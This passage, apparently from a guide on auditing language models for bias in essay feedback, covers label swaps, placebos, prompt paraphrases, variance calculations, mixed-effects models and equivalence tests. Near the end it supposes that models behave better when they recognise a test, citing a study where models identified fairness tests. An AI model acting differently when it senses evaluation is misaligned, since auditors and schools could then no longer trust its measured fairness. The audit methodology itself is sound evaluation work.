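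Both rewrites need the content checks described earlier. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also took two precautions worth copying. They used one model for all the rewriting and compared rewrites with each other, so a reviewer's general preference for model-written prose couldn't explain the result.

An auditor who can't test every combination must choose carefully which ones to drop. Vohra and Ravikiran got a misleading result when Black names ended up on weaker job applications. They had assigned names on a regular schedule that lined up with the numbering of the applications, so each application kept getting names from the same part of the list. The apparent effect vanished once they gave every application the same quota of names from each group.

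The auditor should also start a new chat for every request and send the requests in random order, so that an update to the model can't look like bias.

### Placebo labels

A placebo label is a sentence about the student that shouldn't matter, such as "The student has a locker on the second floor." This sentence is similar in length and form to "The student has an English language learner designation." Suppose the English learner label lowers scores by 0.3 points compared with no description, and the placebos lower them by 0.1. Then only 0.2 points are specific to being an English learner. Two or three different placebos are better than one, since the content of any single placebo might affect scores.

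Rerunning the same prompt can't replace a placebo, such as a harmless paraphrase. Yang and colleagues edited the gender or style of medical cases and asked two Llama models for triage decisions. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the original did. But in 12 of those 14, the edit did not change the answers significantly more than a harmless paraphrase did.

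The placebo should also alter about as much text as the label does. When Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that changed 60 percent of the text instead of 5 percent, the share of answers that changed on one question rose from 6 to 14 percent. A long placebo could therefore hide the effect of a short label. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning could also hide it, so Yang and colleagues interpret a null result as "no different from a paraphrase" and not as proof that gender has no effect.

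The natural placebo for a name change is another name from the same group, such as Michael instead of John. The auditor should check the direction of any change as well as its size, in case Emily consistently gets fewer requests for evidence than John and Michael doesn't.

### One part of a label at a time

Du and colleagues changed the student's name, pronoun and type of school together. Separate swaps would show which of them matters:

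| Part | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | My student John wrote this essay. | My student Emily wrote this essay. |
| Pronoun | My student has submitted his essay. | My student has submitted her essay. |
| School | A student at an all-boys school wrote this essay. | A student at an all-girls school wrote this essay. |

The auditor should also test the whole bundle. If it lowers scores by 0.3 points and each of three separate swaps lowers them by 0.1, their effects add up. If only the bundle lowers scores, the model is responding to the combination.

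Testing all eight combinations would measure this more directly, but it would put Emily in an all-boys school, and the model might react to that mismatch. Corsi and colleagues could test every combination of the parts of their marking prompts because any criteria can be used with any marking strategy.

Each group also needs several names, because a single name suggests something about age and class as well. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and sex. Leaving out any one name changed their main estimates by at most 0.02, so no single name was responsible for the results.

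### Why more essays can't replace more prompts

For each essay and prompt, the auditor subtracts the average score with one label from the average score with the other. The overall estimate is the average of these gaps, and its variance is:

variance = s_e²/E + s_p²/P + 2s²/(EPR)

E is the number of essays, P the number of prompts, and R the number of runs for each label (not readability, as in the earlier equations). The other terms are standard deviations:

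- s_e is how much the group gap varies from essay to essay.
- s_p is how much the group gap varies from prompt to prompt.
- s is how much the score varies when the essay, prompt and label all stay the same.

The last term has a 2 because a gap is the difference between two scores, and each has its own run-to-run variation. The formula leaves out gaps that appear only for particular combinations of essay and prompt. Including them would add a term divided by EP, but that term is usually small.

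The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the estimate should fall within about two standard errors of the true average gap 95 percent of the time. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 points across prompts. With one prompt, the middle term is 0.1² = 0.01, so the standard error is at least 0.1 however many essays the auditor uses. With 25 prompts, the term is 0.01/25 = 0.0004, which contributes only 0.02 to the standard error.

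If we also assume that s_e is 0.4 and s is 0.5, we can compare whole designs:

| Design | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 essays, 1 prompt, 1 run | 1,200 | 0.105 |
| 600 essays, 1 prompt, 10 runs | 12,000 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 essays, 1 prompt, 1 run | 20,000 | 0.100 |
| 100 essays, 6 prompts, 1 run | 1,200 | 0.064 |
| 600 essays, each with one of 25 prompts, 1 run | 1,200 | 0.039 |
| 600 essays, 25 prompts, 1 run | 30,000 | 0.026 |

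Increasing the number of runs tenfold barely reduces the standard error. The fifth design is the most efficient. It distributes 25 prompts among the essays and submits each essay with both labels under the same prompt. It requires no more runs than the first design, and its standard error is a little over a third as large.

The first design also looks much more precise than it is. An auditor who forgot about prompts would leave out the middle term and calculate a standard error of 0.033 instead of 0.105. The resulting "95 percent" confidence interval would contain the true average gap less than half the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found errors of this size in two applications, where standard errors that ignored choices such as the prompt and the judging model were 53 to 70 percent too small.

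Gan and colleagues tested whether spreading requests across many prompts makes an audit more accurate. Each audit collected 200 answers per model, and they compared its result with the model's average over 360 prompts. Audits that used a single prompt were off by 10.6 percentage points, while those that spread the answers across prompts at random were off by 1.9 points. Because the prompts differed in task, role and tone as well as wording, the benefit from paraphrases alone would be smaller.

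### How many paraphrases, and of what kind

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends six to ten paraphrases and uses simulated data to show that an auditor learns little from fewer. With four prompts, the estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.996.

Whether to spend most of the budget on prompts depends on the task. When Messing broke down the variance in safety ratings of chatbot replies, the choice of judging models accounted for 44 percent and prompt wording for less than half a percent. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find the sources of variation. A pilot for a bias audit should measure variation in the score gap rather than in the scores themselves.

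Nobody seems to have measured s_p for essay feedback, and the 0.1 in the example is only an illustration. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, paraphrases barely changed the racial gap. If essay feedback were similar, one prompt would be almost enough, but the auditor can't know that without trying several.

What counts as a paraphrase is also debatable. Kishore suggests varying the order of the marking criteria, the role given to the model and the output format, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) is stricter. It allows typos, line breaks and synonyms, but treats a prompt with reordered criteria as a new instrument that needs its own test.

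Kishore's wider definition suits a classroom audit better, because a teacher who lists grammar before argument doesn't think she is making a different request. But "Please be strict about grammar" does ask for something different, so the auditor should compare it directly with the ordinary request instead of averaging over the two.

Software can produce paraphrases in bulk. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) made 54 versions of every prompt by combining rephrased parts and changing their order, but the cost limited that experiment to three models. The paper also warns that paraphrases written by a language model may introduce that model's biases. Asking a dozen teachers how they would word the request avoids this and probably gives more realistic prompts.

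Varied prompts matter even more when an audit ranks several tools. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) found that changing the prompt changed how models ranked on bias, so a district that tested only one wording might buy a more biased tool.

### A statistical model to match

A mixed-effects model estimates the gap and its variation together. For the requests with the English learner or native speaker label, it could be:

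score = a + tG + b(readability) + k(G × readability) + u + vG + w + xG + noise

G is 1 for the English learner label and 0 for the native speaker label. Readability is measured in standard deviations from the average essay, so t is the gap between the two labels for an essay of average readability. The numbers a, t, b and k are fixed effects, meaning they stay the same throughout.

The other letters are random effects, which vary from one essay or prompt to the next. Each essay has its own u, for how well it scores in general, and its own v, for how far its gap is from the average. Each prompt has a w and an x, defined the same way. The software estimates how widely each effect varies, rather than a separate value for every essay and prompt. The spreads of v and x are s_e and s_p, except that s_e now leaves out whatever readability explains.

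In lme4, a free package for the statistical language R, the model can be written in one line: `score ~ label * readability + (label | essay) + (label | prompt)`. The package also fits a generalised version for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a comment asks for evidence. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends such models for evaluating AI.

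The spread of x measures the interaction between group and prompt. Suppose t is −0.10 and s_p is 0.15. English learners would then lose a tenth of a point on average, but the label would raise their scores with about a quarter of wordings. If t were 0 and s_p still 0.15, the tool would be fair on average but still unfair in most classrooms, because each teacher tends to reuse one prompt.

The interaction of group with readability is k. If t is −0.10 and k is +0.05, the label lowers the score by 0.15 points on an essay one standard deviation less readable than average, and has no effect on an essay two standard deviations more readable than average. That would suggest the label makes the model penalize awkward sentences more heavily. A negative k could mean that awkward writing had already revealed the writer's group, so the label added no information.

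The auditor should not read b as the effect of readability, because students who write readable essays may also argue better. The rewrites keep the content fixed, so adding a term for the style of each version separates the effect of style from that of content. The interaction between this term and the label shows whether the model penalizes informal writing less in one group than in another.

The analysis should also include a term for each deliberate difference between prompts, such as strictness about grammar, and a term for its interaction with the label. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) gives an idea of how large such an interaction can be. Assigning the model a role cut the difference between two dialects from 2.03 to 0.67 points on a ten-point bias scale, although the benefit of such prompts varied by model.

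### Comparing comments

Comments need some cleaning before anyone compares them. In a label swap, every comment is about the same essay, so the main risk is that comments repeat words from the label. With rewritten essays, or essays by different students, the quotations differ too. The auditor should:

1. Count the quotations and corrections in each comment, since quoting more of one group's mistakes is a real difference in feedback.
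2. Replace names, pronouns and other words from the label with neutral ones.
3. Delete quotations from the essay, along with any other run of four or more words that the comment shares with it.
4. If the experiment swapped words in the essay, make the same swaps in the comments on one version, so that both say "cowgirls".

After cleaning, "Good job, Emily! Your line 'I learned how to talk to people' shows what you gained" becomes "Good job, [student]! Your line [quotation] shows what you gained." Cleaning can remove too much. The word "English" is in the English learner label, but a comment explaining how English forms the past tense does more than repeat that label. The auditor should therefore report the comparison both with and without the cleaning.

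An easy first test is to train a simple program to predict the group label from the cleaned comment. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026) did this with replies to library users. If the program did better than chance, a second analysis found the words that identified the group. The paper calls this a necessary first screen but not a sufficient test. It detects differences in vocabulary but can't show which group got better help.

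At least two human coders should read the comments separately, in random order, and without knowing the labels. They should answer narrow questions, such as how many changes each comment asks for and whether it gives a reason for each one. Asking the coders to guess the labels afterwards is a good way to check that the cleaning worked.

A language model can label thousands of comments, but the auditor has to check its labels against human ones. In Gan and colleagues' study, three models voted on whether explanations endorsed a stereotype. On a sample chosen to be difficult, the vote matched the final human label 76 percent of the time, or 91 percent when all three models agreed. Keeping only the unanimous cases would raise accuracy but discard the subtle comments, where bias may be easiest to miss.

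A model coder can also reintroduce the readability confound if its ratings depend on style. Suppose the tool uses shorter words when writing to English learners, and the coder rates feedback with longer words as more substantial. The ratings will then show English learners getting less substantial advice, even if the advice itself is identical.

Model scores can agree well with human scores and still reward length. Kishore added 0.23 points to simulated model scores for each standard deviation of length, and the scores still passed every standard check of agreement with human raters. The reward showed up only when Kishore tested whether the difference between model and human scores depended on length.

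An auditor can test a coder more directly by rewriting some comments in plainer words and having it code both versions. If the codes change, the coder is reacting to style. Using a coder from a different company than the tool also helps, since models tend to rate text from their own family higher. Gan and colleagues checked for this bias by dropping each model's votes on its own answers, which barely changed their main result.

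### Before claiming that no bias was found

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), an audit of invented pain scores, found no demographic bias but had data from only 51 participants. The paper rightly notes that this result is not evidence that bias is absent.

To claim that a gap is negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first picks a margin, which is the smallest gap that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap below minus the margin and the other to rule out a gap above plus the margin. Both tests succeed at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between these two limits.

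Suppose the margin is 0.1 points and the estimated gap is −0.02. With the 600 essays and single prompt from the table above, the 90 percent interval runs from −0.19 to +0.15, so the audit is inconclusive. With the same essays spread over 25 prompts, the interval runs from −0.08 to +0.04, so any average gap is probably too small to matter. Individual prompts could still have larger gaps, which is a reason to report s_p as well.

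A gap can be real and still negligible. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the 95 percent interval for the advantage of Black applicants ran from 0.002 to 0.092 points, which just excludes zero before any correction for multiple tests. But the equivalence test also succeeded, because the upper end of the 90 percent interval was 0.084, below the 0.090 margin they had taken from the gap in an earlier study.

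The choice of margin matters a great deal, and auditors have chosen it in different ways:

- *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used 0.30 on a five-point scale to show that people rated edited and unedited answers as equally good. That seems reasonable for checking rewrites but too generous for a gap between groups of students.
- *Relative Bias* (2025) derives the margin from how much a set of comparison models differ from one another. If all of those models are biased, however, a biased tool will pass.

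It seems better to base the margin on the consequences for students. If a school rounds scores to whole grades, a gap of 0.1 points changes the grade of about one student in ten. A district that finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin, which requires a bigger audit.

Auditors can also check whether their audit could have found a gap by planting one. They subtract, say, 0.2 points from the scores with one label and run the analysis again. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps in their rankings, they recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

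The opposite risk is finding bias that isn't there. Eight labels, four models and ten features of the comments give 320 comparisons, and about 16 of them would be significant at the 5 percent level even if no label had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00016. This protects well against false positives but misses many real effects.

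The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold of 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests. Every result up to the last p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count. Only the first would count under Bonferroni. Roughly speaking, Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the findings to 5 percent.

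With either correction, a developer could hide a real gap by adding hundreds of pointless comparisons. Naming the main comparison in advance and testing it by itself prevents this.

### What to report

Published guidance is still general. NIST put a draft of recommended practices for testing language models out for comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but it isn't specific to bias or to schools. Kishore's checklist for model ratings covers prompts, settings and agreement with human raters. For a bias audit of essay feedback, a short list would be:

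- the question, main comparison and margin, and when the auditor fixed them
- the model's version, its settings and the dates of the requests
- every prompt, label and placebo, word for word
- the source of the essays, their range of readability and the checks on any rewrites
- the numbers of essays, prompts and runs, and how the auditor combined them
- the gap with its confidence interval, and how much it varied across essays, prompts and runs
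- the gap under each prompt and at each level of readability
- refusals and unusable replies for each label
- how the auditor cleaned and coded the comments, and how well the coders agreed
- every comparison the auditor made, including those that found nothing

Audits need to report refusals separately because leaving them out can hide a difference between groups. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) excluded refusals from its bias scores but reported their rates, so readers could see whether a model refused more often when the prompt mentioned a group. Publishing the raw replies is also worthwhile because nobody can repeat the audit once a company retires the model.

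### Cost

The full design for the district needs 300 × 3 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 90,000 requests for one model, which would cost $900 at an assumed price of one cent each. If each version of an essay instead gets two of the ten prompts and a single run, the total falls to 9,000 requests and $90. With the standard deviations assumed earlier, the standard error of the label gap for the original essays rises only from 0.040 to 0.049, so spending the extra $810 would add little precision to that estimate.

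Most of the cost is labor. Two coders who each spend three minutes on each of 400 comments will work 40 hours in total, and checking the rewrites takes more time. A district with little money could drop the rewrites and keep the placebos and paraphrases, but it would then learn little about why awkward essays get the feedback they do.

### Does this still resemble a classroom?

An audit with everything controlled may only measure how a model behaves in audits, because a teacher is unlikely to type "The student has an English language learner designation", let alone mention a locker. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern. It compared sentences built from templates with more natural paraphrases and found that the templates roughly doubled the separation between demographic groups in the models' internal representations. The study didn't measure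 the models' replies, so we can't halve the gaps from label swaps, but artificial text may well exaggerate them.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models, in a separate session, what their earlier requests had been for. The models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time when four identical applications had appeared side by side under different names, and never when an application had appeared alone. This is reassuring for essay feedback, where the model usually sees one student at a time. But a sentence stating the student's race is more conspicuous than a name and could still reveal the test.

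An auditor can measure the effect of a prompt's artificiality by making the test more or less obvious. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* varied whether prompts explicitly mentioned gender and whether they included a formal instruction. For essays, the auditor could state the English learner designation in its own sentence in some prompts, and include it in a student record with attendance and reading level in others. If the gap in feedback is the same in both, artificiality probably isn't causing it.

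The audit counts every prompt equally, but teachers may use some wordings constantly and others almost never. Gan and colleagues point out that they weighted their own prompts equally for coverage, not because people use them equally often. If the tool's owner can supply anonymised prompts from real use, the auditor can weight the results by how often each wording appears.

The main reply to the objection is that realism alone can't identify causes. The comparisons of real essays by first language were realistic but left it unclear whether the feedback depended on who wrote the essays or how they were written. The controlled part of the audit is meant to separate those explanations. The auditor can then use its results to predict the gap in a sample of real requests and compare that prediction with the gap in the feedback students received. If the real gap is three times as large as predicted,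 the audit has missed something that happens in classrooms, such as teachers asking follow-up questions about only some students.
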